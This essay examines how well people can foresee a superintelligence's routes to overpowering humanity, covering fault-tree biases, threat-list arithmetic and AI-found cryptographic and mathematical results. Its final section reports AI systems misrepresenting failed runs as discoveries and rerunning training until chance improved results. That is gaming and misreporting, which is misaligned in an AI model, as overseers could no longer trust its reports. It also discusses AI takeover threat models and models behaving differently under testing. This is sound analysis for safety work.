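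The air conditioner example is persuasive evidence about knowledge, but not direct evidence about intelligence. The people who invented air conditioning had the same sort of brains as people in the 11th century. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, similarly points out that Newton had more discoveries to build on than Archimedes because he lived later. An 11th-century genius could not have designed an air conditioner just by thinking harder. The strong form therefore applies to a superintelligence only if it learns important facts that people don't know, through experiments or by noticing what people have missed in existing data. It very probably would, since human scientists keep learning such facts, but experiments take time.

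People today also know far more about how nature works than anyone did in the 11th century. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people understand the physics of energy so well that a superintelligence would probably build something they had at least considered. That seems right for power stations, but the argument is less convincing for the brain or the immune system, where researchers still regularly discover basic mechanisms.

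Premise 4 doesn't depend on the strong form. A plan could use only known facts and still combine them in a way nobody had thought of.

### Where the chess comparison is weak

An agent can be both unpredictable and incompetent, as RandomBlue is. Arbital gives another example, an AI that searches for solutions where people have trouble looking and surprises them, even though it is worse at the task overall. So an AI doing something no one expected shows that people had not thought of everything, but it doesn't show that the AI is stronger than they are.

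In chess, people have separate evidence of strength because they know all the rules and have the results of a great many games. The commenter with the thermostat makes the same point about Kasparov, whose past wins are good evidence that he will win again, even for people who have no idea how he does it. No superintelligence has a record at anything. To judge how well one would do at a task such as outmaneuvering a government, people have to rely on the behavior of weaker systems or on the definition of "superintelligence," and the definition is not evidence of what a real machine will be able to do.

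Skill in one domain also may not transfer to others. The best chess programs can only play chess. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly every cognitive task, but its lead could be enormous at some and small at others. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be much better at playing chess than at teaching kindergarten. They expect its lead to be smallest in long-range strategy, because the world is too chaotic for elaborate plans of moves and countermoves to help much.

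Their evidence includes cognitive test scores for Swedish men. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors averaged 7.4, but the executives earned three times as much. If running a large organization depended mainly on this kind of ability, one might expect the executives to score higher. This is weak evidence about machines, because the averages all lie within a narrow band of human ability and people become chief executives for many reasons besides being good strategists. The argument about chaos is better, and chaos is one of the limits that apply to any mind.

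### Limits that hold for any intelligence

Some things are impossible however clever the agent. It can't get more energy out of a machine than goes in, and it can't send a signal faster than light. A heat engine running between a source at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can't turn more than half the heat into work. Logic sets limits too. Researchers proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw with perfect play, so a superintelligence could not beat an opponent who followed their solution.

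These physical limits let people reject some plans without examining them, such as any design for a perpetual motion machine. But most strategic questions concern plans well within the limits. The speed of light hardly constrains an AI on Earth, since light can travel halfway round the planet in about 0.07 seconds. Conservation of energy rules out creating energy from nothing, but sunlight delivers thousands of times more energy to Earth than people use. The laws of physics also give no grounds for dismissing a plan to win an election or corner a market, since they allow such plans to succeed or fail.

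Limits also apply only to the methods they describe. Ordinary chemical reactions cannot turn lead into gold, but physicists have done it in tiny quantities with a particle accelerator. *What could a superintelligent AI do* points out that the known laws themselves may be incomplete, as Newton's theory of gravity was before Einstein. That is possible, but new laws can also rule options out, as Einstein's did by setting a speed limit that Newton's physics lacked.

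Chaos sets a more relevant limit, because it restricts what anyone can foresee. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. Starting from an error the width of an atom, 12 bounces give

$$10^{-10}\ \text{m} \times 5^{12} \approx 0.024\ \text{m},$$

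or about the size of a disk. Extra precision helps very little, since measuring the ball's position five times more accurately makes only one more bounce predictable. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days for a similar reason. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, suggest that parts of human behavior may be chaotic too, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

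Several readers replied that an agent needn't predict what it can control. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build roofs. A good pinball player can't work out the ball's path, but uses the flippers to keep it where the next shot is manageable. This is a strong reply, but steering requires the player to keep watching the ball and hitting it. Unlike the ball, people might try to get away, and if they based some of their decisions on random numbers, even a superintelligence could not know those decisions in advance.

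Computational difficulty is a weaker limit than it looks. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, the time that known methods need to find an exact answer grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. But Gwern notes that by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. A strategist who can get that close rarely needs the exact answer. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that machines would only need better rules of thumb than people have, not exact solutions, to defeat humanity.

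### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) turns the chess argument into a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

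The proof shows at most that no unaided person can predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions. People might still predict some of them. A novice can predict Deep Blue's next move when it has only one legal move, and anyone who plays tic-tac-toe well can predict how a superintelligence would respond to most threats in that game. The proof also can't show which decisions people would fail to predict, and those might be trivial or critical.

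Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He defines unpredictability as being unable to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and allows that people may do better than chance and foresee outcomes. He quotes Bostrom's view that we can predict a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated systems whose exact behavior nobody can find without running them step by step. They found that they could still predict some of these systems on a larger scale by ignoring the fine detail.

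Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. The proof doesn't support this, because people can sometimes guarantee that a system stays within limits without predicting exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could make it check that every move was legal. To do the same for an AI acting in the world, its developers would need a definition of harm as exact as the rules of chess and a way to check the AI's actions against it, neither of which anyone has.

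## Why lists of possible failures leave things out

Engineers usually list the ways a complicated machine could fail rather than try to predict everything it will do. A common kind of list is a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with a failure, such as a reactor meltdown, and branches into its possible causes and then into the causes of those causes. Engineers estimate how often each basic cause occurs and combine the estimates to calculate the chance of the original failure. Threat lists about AI serve a similar purpose but are based on much less data. Anyone who reads either kind of list has to judge how much it leaves out, and psychologists have tested how well people do this.

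### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems." Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many delays came from each branch.

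Some participants saw a version with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned them that the categories probably didn't cover everything, and said that this was why the last branch was there. Anyone who noticed that the ignition system was missing, for instance, should have counted ignition failures under "all other problems." Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give these results for students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average:

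| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would match the full-tree group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

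The last column gives the matching share, which is the sum of what the full-tree group gave to "all other problems" and to the three missing branches. The mechanics' figure started at 6 percent and needed to rise by 38.1 points to match. It rose by 15.5 points, about 41 percent of the way. The two groups of students went 16 percent and 28 percent of the way. Summaries often say that the mechanics adjusted half as much as they should have, because their final figure was about half the matching share, but that calculation treats them as starting from zero.

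The first of these student groups behaved almost as though the missing branches didn't exist. Suppose they had forgotten them completely and divided the 100 delays among the other four branches in the same proportions as the full-tree group. They would have blamed the battery for 43.2 delays and "all other problems" for 12.8. Their actual averages were 43.2 and 14.0.

The experiment used tiny groups of mechanics and compared two sets of guesses, with no record of real breakdowns to show which was closer to the truth. The people with the full tree may have overestimated some rare causes because those causes were listed. The results show that people's answers depend heavily on which causes are listed, but they don't show that the shorter tree produced all of the error.

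The task also assumed that the car had failed, so the shares had to add up to 100. Readers of a threat list instead have to judge how likely a failure is. In a second study that addressed this question more directly, people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full tree. So a short list can make the whole danger look smaller, even to readers who know that it is incomplete.

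### Why people overlook missing causes

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found the same bias in hospitality managers in 1988, so it isn't peculiar to students or mechanics. There are at least three possible explanations. One is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a cause is harder to recall when its heading isn't on the page. Another is ambiguity. If the labels are vague, someone who remembers a faulty starter motor might count it as a battery problem. The third is credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would be sensible if a good mechanic had drawn it. If this explanation is right, the participants reasoned correctly from a tree that misled them.

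Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately had people think of causes and sort causes into branches. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity can make the problem worse.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), Chezy Ofir found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate, but still didn't adjust fully for missing branches. In another of Ofir's experiments, people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few causes remained. This feeling mainly influenced people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable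 people relied on the causes they had recalled.

A group that spends an afternoon thinking of ways an AI could defeat humanity might make the same mistake. When its members run out of ideas, they may feel they have covered nearly everything, even though they have listed only the ways that were easy to think of.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a simpler mechanism in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Each possibility starts at about 14 percent in a list of seven and 25 percent in a list of four, so the starting probability of "all other problems" depends on how many headings there are, not on what they cover. If this explanation is right, readers of a study with three main headings, such as RAND's on extinction from AI, would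 tend to give other routes a higher probability than readers of a study that split the same three into 20. Fox and Clemen also found that the bias was weaker in people who knew the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still had it.

Intelligence agencies have to judge the likelihood of events that have never happened before. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects psychological findings for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer warns that when people can't think of a plausible story leading to an event, they tend to judge it impossible or very unlikely. His example is the breakup of the Soviet Union, which was hard to imagine because nothing in the previous 50 years resembled it. Premise 4 rules out inferring that an event is unlikely because we can't imagine how it would happen, and experienced analysts evidently needed a warning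 against that inference.

### What engineers have missed

The researchers in the car experiment knew what was missing because they had removed it. Nobody removes branches from a real fault tree, so a better test of real lists is whether experts who tried to be complete have left out something that mattered.

In the 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission paid for the most ambitious fault trees yet, in a three-year, $3 million study of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it with Saul Levine, a member of the commission's staff. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they needed engineers who could identify the many sequences of malfunctions leading to a meltdown, although no such meltdown had ever happened. The study's executive summary gave very low accident probabilities with more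 confidence than the data justified. In 1978 a review committee wrote that it was "certain that the error bands are understated," but it could not say by how much.

The study was still useful. It had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, both of which played a part in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the industry took the method more seriously after the accident. A list of possible failures can therefore show where to look for problems even when it is a poor basis for estimating how likely an accident is.

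Slovic and colleagues collected examples of what experts tend to miss. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. If each system had failed independently one time in 100, all five would have failed together only once in

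$$100^5 = 10\ \text{billion}$$

times. Every one of the five could have been on an engineer's list, and the list would still have missed the accident, because what it lacked was a connection between them.

Safety measures can also create new dangers. Dams and levees make floods rarer, which encourages people to build on land that used to flood. When a flood does come, it does so much more damage that the average yearly loss can be higher than before. A list of flood risks written before the levee existed would leave out the houses that people later built behind it. Nobody was trying to defeat the levee, and an opponent that studied a defense and looked for ways around it would presumably cause even more failures that the list left out.

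These examples were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often expert lists are incomplete, but they do show that training and effort don't guarantee completeness.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that the same thing happens to scientists. They often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they have considered. This works well when they have considered all the serious rivals, as when a detective checks everyone who had a key. But if they haven't considered the true explanation, eliminating the rivals will leave them with a false one.

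In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory without thinking of an alternative that fit the evidence of the time just as well, and which later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. If past scientists regularly missed serious rivals to their fundamental theories, present ones are probably missing some too.

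Charles Darwin's theory of heredity is one of Stanford's main cases. Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's traits to the child. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton later suggested that parent and child resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material, which the parent's body doesn't make. No new experiment was needed to think of this, but Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered it.

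Anjan Chakravartty replied in 2008 that unconceived alternatives may be less of a problem than Stanford thinks. Many philosophers who believe that science tells us about the world claim only that certain parts of current theories are true, and that later theories will keep those parts. If they can identify those parts, it doesn't matter that nobody has thought of the later theories yet.

Structural realists such as Ioannis Votsis hold that when a theory is replaced, its structure survives, meaning the relations that its equations describe. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects, assuming that light was a vibration in a substance called the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether and kept Fresnel's equations. Someone in the 1820s who trusted the equations but not the ether would have had nothing to give up when physicists adopted the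 previously unconceived alternative.

Both replies are persuasive if scientists can tell in advance which parts of a theory will survive, but Stanford doubts they can. We can easily pick out Fresnel's equations now as the part that survived, but his contemporaries had good reasons to think that a wave needed a medium.

Others answer that far more people are looking for alternatives today than in Darwin's time. Stanford replied in 2015 that peer review and large research grants discourage scientists from pursuing unusual ideas. Having more people would also help less if they all had the same training.

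The replies suggest that an argument for safety should rest on a requirement shared by every route to disaster, rather than on a list of routes. A museum can't list every way to steal a large statue, but it knows that every thief has to get the statue out of the building, so it can guard the doors. Someone who doubts that an AI could kill everyone might likewise look for a shared requirement, such as machines that can keep the AI running without people. This argument depends on every route having the requirement, and a route nobody has thought of might not have it, just as the museum might not have foreseen a thief who cuts the statue up or persuades the museum to lend it.

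Attack routes also differ from theories, because there may be no attack route that works. Something must explain heredity, so if all the known theories are false, a true one must be missing from the list. Stanford's history supports the claim that people's threat lists are incomplete, but the missing routes might all be ones that would fail.

### The arithmetic of the remainder

The *unlisted remainder* consists of all the routes that a threat list leaves out. Suppose the list has *n* routes, and let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the first would work, *p*<sub>2</sub> the chance that the second would work but the first would not, and so on down the list, so that nothing counts twice. Let *u* be the chance that no listed route would work but some unlisted one would. The total chance that the AI has a working route is then

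$$T = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n + u.$$

For example, suppose a list has four routes with chances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent, and that *u* is 15 percent. The total chance that some route works is 25 percent. In 100 equally likely versions of the world, a listed route works in 10, only an unlisted route works in 15, and no route works in the other 75.

A critic now proves that none of the four listed routes would work. That eliminates 10 of the 100 worlds, and an unlisted route works in 15 of the remaining 90, so the total falls from 25 percent to about 17 percent. Someone who had never thought about *u*, and had in effect set it to zero, would say that the total had fallen from 10 percent to zero.

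The critic's work can also be evidence about routes that aren't on the list. Suppose all four listed routes fail for the same reason, and that reason also eliminates 10 of the 15 worlds in which only an unlisted route works. Then 80 worlds are left and an unlisted route works in 5 of them, so the chance that any route works is about 6 percent. If instead each listed route failed because of its own small flaw, the critic would have learned little about the unlisted ones. A critic who finds one obstacle shared by all four routes therefore has a much better case than one who finds four unrelated mistakes.

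But the 15 percent is invented. *How Many Alternatives?*, a philosophy paper on this kind of problem, points out that standard methods of probability assume a complete list of possible outcomes, which people making predictions or diagnoses often don't have. Adding "something else" makes any list complete in name, but it is hard to say how likely "something else" is, or what evidence would count for or against it, without knowing what it is.

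Asking experts for a number may not solve this, because experts can be overconfident even about subjects far more familiar than superintelligence. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of including the right answer, but none of the seven ranges included it. If their ranges had been as reliable as they thought and their errors had been unrelated, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

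### Estimating the remainder from past cases

When there are plenty of past cases, statisticians have a surprisingly simple way to estimate how much is missing. I. J. Good, who later wrote about the ultraintelligent machine, published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German codes during the war. The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next case will be of a type nobody has seen before as

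$$u \approx \frac{n_1}{N},$$

where *N* is the number of cases so far and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that have turned up exactly once.

If a garage has recorded the causes of 200 starting failures, and six of those causes appear only once, the rule puts the chance that the next car will have a new problem at 6 in 200, or 3 percent. This is reasonable because, when each record is compared with the other 199, six have a cause that appears nowhere else and would have been new if they had come last. The other 194 records would have had a familiar cause. The next car probably has about the same 3 percent chance of having a new problem.

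This works only if the next case arises in the same way as the earlier ones. Broken cars meet that condition well enough because nobody chooses their faults, but a thief might study past cases and deliberately choose a method that hasn't been seen before. Suppose a bank has recorded 1,000 attempted frauds, and ten of the methods appear only once. The rule gives a 1 percent chance that the next attempt will use a new method. But if the bank now blocks every method in its records, a fraudster who knows this will use a new method if there is one, so the true chance might be close to 100 percent.

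A superintelligence looking for a way past people's defenses would be more like the fraudster than the car. AI systems have already found security flaws that years of expert review missed, so an AI might use methods that aren't on people's lists. The rule also needs past cases, and there are no past attacks by a superintelligence, so *N* is zero and the rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

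Developers could apply the rule to the tricks that today's AI systems try during safety tests. This might help them estimate how often the same system would surprise them in the same tests. They would learn much less about a more capable system, which could think of other tricks and might behave differently if it knew someone was testing it.

### How long lists inflate risk

People who worry about gaps in a list may be tempted to make it longer, but long lists can also mislead. Suppose a writer describes 100 ways in which an AI could kill everyone, and a reader gives each a 1 percent chance because anything lower seems overconfident. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

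$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The reader never thought any route was likely, but has ended up with a 63 percent chance of disaster. If the reader had given each route a tenth of a percent, the total would have been under 10 percent, and at a hundredth of a percent each, about 1 percent. Few people can tell by intuition whether a strange event has a 1 percent chance or a 0.01 percent chance, so the total depends mostly on which small number seems reasonable to the reader.

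The total chance also depends on how the routes overlap. It would be 1 percent if all 100 worked in exactly the same circumstances, for instance whenever the AI had enough robots, and 100 percent if no two could ever work in the same circumstances. Assuming independence gives a figure between these extremes, but that is rarely a safe assumption about AI attack routes, because many of them need the same abilities and would meet the same obstacles.

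Psychologists have found that dividing up a possibility makes it seem more likely. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause of a car's failure to start more weight when the fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around this pattern in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so "a crash, a fire, a fall or any other accident" tends to seem more likely than "an accident," although the two mean the same thing. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely. A writer could therefore make an AI victory seem more likely by dividing it into 40 routes and leaving "people stop it" as a single item. An opponent could make it seem less likely by listing 40 ways to stop an AI and leaving its victory as a single item.

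The same bias may explain both the car experiment and the effect of a long list. People give too much weight to the items listed, which makes a short list look too complete and a long one too frightening. These two errors won't reliably cancel out, because they affect different terms in the sum, so someone can overestimate every *p* on a long list and still set *u* too low.

Splitting has the opposite effect when a writer divides one plan into steps that must all succeed. If a plan had 100 independent steps and a cautious reader gave none of them more than a 99 percent chance, the reader would give the whole plan at most a 37 percent chance of working, even if every step was actually almost certain. But readers often don't multiply the chances. In Heuer's example, three events with a 70 percent chance each have only about a 34 percent chance of all happening, assuming they are independent,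 but people who average the chances will put the whole story at 70 percent. Plausible details can therefore make a story more convincing even though each one makes it less likely to be true. A vivid published account of how an AI might win can make readers overestimate the chance of that particular route.

People can avoid most of these problems if they can count failures without sorting them by cause. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. That figure includes dams that failed for reasons nobody had listed, and it stays the same whether an engineer divides the causes into five groups or 50. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 after its engineers had become certain they had solved the many problems that came up during construction. The record of other dams would have given them a reason to doubt that. An engineer using the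 record still has to decide whether the new dam is enough like the old ones. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence, so people have to compare it with some other set of past contests, and they disagree about which ones are similar enough to count.

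## What AI systems have found that experts had missed

Nobody has seen a superintelligence search for anything, but weaker AI systems have searched many places where experts had already looked. The lessons for threat lists depend on what kind of thing the AI found.

An AI system's discovery might be a *new instance of a known type*. Cryptographers know that any code may have a hidden mathematical weakness, so a weakness in one more code belongs to a type they already know. The discovery might also be a *new method for a known goal*. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move, played by AlphaGo, hardly any professional would have considered. But the program's goal was to win at Go, and the move was one of about 325 open points on the board.

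Findings of a *type nobody had described* are much rarer, and only they directly show that a list of types was incomplete. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher published a way to work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. A careful list of ways to break a code, written a year earlier, would probably have included mathematical shortcuts, programming mistakes and stolen keys, but not timing.

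These labels depend on how broad the headings are. A heading such as "learning the key from something the computer gives away" would have covered Kocher's method. A finding counts as a new type only if nobody reading the old headings would have thought to look for it.

### A signature scheme that survived two years of review

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Léo Ducas, a cryptographer at Leiden University, and several colleagues designed it to stay secure even against quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures now in use. They entered it in a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in 2022, and it passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released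 to the public, then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage costs.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits. Breaking a scheme with *k* bits of strength takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work. For the smallest version of HAWK, experts had expected an attack to take 2<sup>64</sup> steps, and Claude's takes about 2<sup>38</sup>. That makes it faster by a factor of

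$$\frac{2^{64}}{2^{38}} = 2^{26} \approx 67\ \text{million}.$$

The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore its intended strength. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which bigger keys would ruin, so its designers withdrew it from the competition.

Only one Anthropic researcher worked with the model. They knew theoretical computer science but were not an expert on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that HAWK is based on, and mostly advised it on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. Two copies of Claude looked into this. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, the other found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages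 they agreed that it worked.

This weakness is a new instance of a known type. NIST asks reviewers to look for such weaknesses, and people have found serious ones late in the process before, as when they broke SIKE, an earlier candidate, in an hour on a laptop.

Experts probably could have found the attack on HAWK too. Ducas says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only "one modest step" was missing. A missing step often looks modest once someone has pointed it out, but there is better evidence than hindsight, because a human reached similar results later the same week. (That person may have had some help from the news that an attack existed.)

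In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) adds that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Green thinks too few people have studied problems like this one for anybody to be certain that no good attacks remain. So "two years of expert review" may have involved much less work than the phrase suggests.

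HAWK is a reason to raise one of the *p*s in the previous section's sum rather than *u*, because reviewers had already listed this kind of danger. They looked for it for two years without finding the weakness. People who rule out a listed route because experts have checked it could be wrong for the same reason.

### Attacks on weakened ciphers

Anthropic also had Claude study AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128, the version with the shortest keys, scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study it by attacking weaker versions with fewer rounds. Claude made the best known attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, mainly by inventing a technique that avoids guessing among 256 possible values. The technique is a new method for a known goal. Green considers this a small advance on work from 2013, and the attack remains impractical because an attacker would first need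 the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages.

Claude first said that the job couldn't be done. After some early failures, it wrote that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence." The researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and so don't try. In a few more messages, the researcher told it not to switch to an easier target or settle for simple attacks, and three days later it had the main idea. Claude had made the error described in premise 4 by taking a failed search as good evidence that there was nothing to find.

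Other ciphers gave way further:

| Cipher | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2<sup>98</sup> pairs of messages and 2<sup>86</sup> steps | Fewer than 2<sup>30</sup> messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2<sup>70</sup> pairs of messages and 2<sup>90</sup> decryptions | Practical to run |

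Nobody has broken the full version of either cipher, or of AES. Claude managed improvements of less than tenfold against three other well-known designs. Anthropic doesn't say how many targets Claude made no progress on, so these results can't provide a success rate.

### Old problems in mathematics

Cryptographers had spent a few years on HAWK, but mathematicians had worked on the invariant subspace problem for more than half a century, according to Brownlowe (2023), in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*. Roughly, when a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an *invariant subspace*, a smaller space that the motion maps into itself. The problem is whether every operator (a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way) on a Hilbert space must have an invariant subspace other than the single point at the center and the whole space.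 Hilbert spaces have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. In the full statement, the space is complex, separable and infinite-dimensional, the operator is linear and bounded, and the subspace is closed.

In December 2026 an internal Claude model proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no, by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer version of the proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers, which all accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

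Mathematicians already knew of operators like this on other spaces. Per Enflo and Charles Read built some in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. So Claude's operator is a new instance of a known type, although the construction may count as a new method. It is harder to attribute experts' failure to find this operator to a lack of effort. In 2023 Enflo, who probably knew as much about such operators as anyone alive, posted a paper arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace, which Claude's result contradicts. Experts could follow the answer once they had it, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published an explanation of the construction for human readers.

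The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in a similar way in July 2026. Ott-Heinrich Keller had proposed in 1939 that a certain kind of formula for moving points around can always be reversed by another formula of the same general kind. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a formula of this kind in three dimensions that cannot be reversed this way. Here too, mathematicians had described exactly what a counterexample would look like but had never found one.

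In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, and released millions of lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean to verify it. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Someone writing ten pages a day would need 68 years to write it down, so no individual could have produced it by trying a little harder. There may be a much shorter proof that people could have found. Either way, this one is a new method for a known goal, since Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859.

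### Software flaws

AI has also found many ordinary software flaws. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports Google figures showing that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. In July, Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reported that the number of flaws found in popular technology products was on pace to roughly double the 2025 total.

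Most of the software flaws that AI systems have found and experts had missed are probably new instances of known types, such as a program reading past the end of its own memory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is changing the types of flaw that people discover, but this could just mean that some familiar types now make up a larger share. Experts missed most of these flaws because there is far more software than they have time to read closely.

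Attackers have used very few of the flaws. The security firm VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 percent and says it has hardly changed. For flaws that AI discovered, the share was about 1 percent in July, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. This is good evidence that finding a flaw is a long way from doing damage with it. It is less reassuring about the total amount of damage, because a steady share of a growing number is a growing number. At 1.4 percent, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers used, while 50,000 would include only 700. Google's figures show a similar rise, with exploitation up by almost 100 percent, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. (Google counted only 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared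 with 127 in all of 2025, so it must define exploitation more narrowly than VulnCheck does.)

Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers turning published flaws into working attacks more quickly, "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them). So AI seems so far to have helped attackers more with flaws that were already on a list than with new ones.

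### Work that is hard to check

The same generation of AI systems does much worse at ordinary research. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. According to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

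*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as a major discovery about what the models could do. In general, the systems did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgment.

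Epoch AI also tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 made no improvement, but repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made its results look better. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper still couldn't match its method, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

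In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after testing them on poor data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. They finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, Claude also gave up too soon on AES, until a person told it to keep going.

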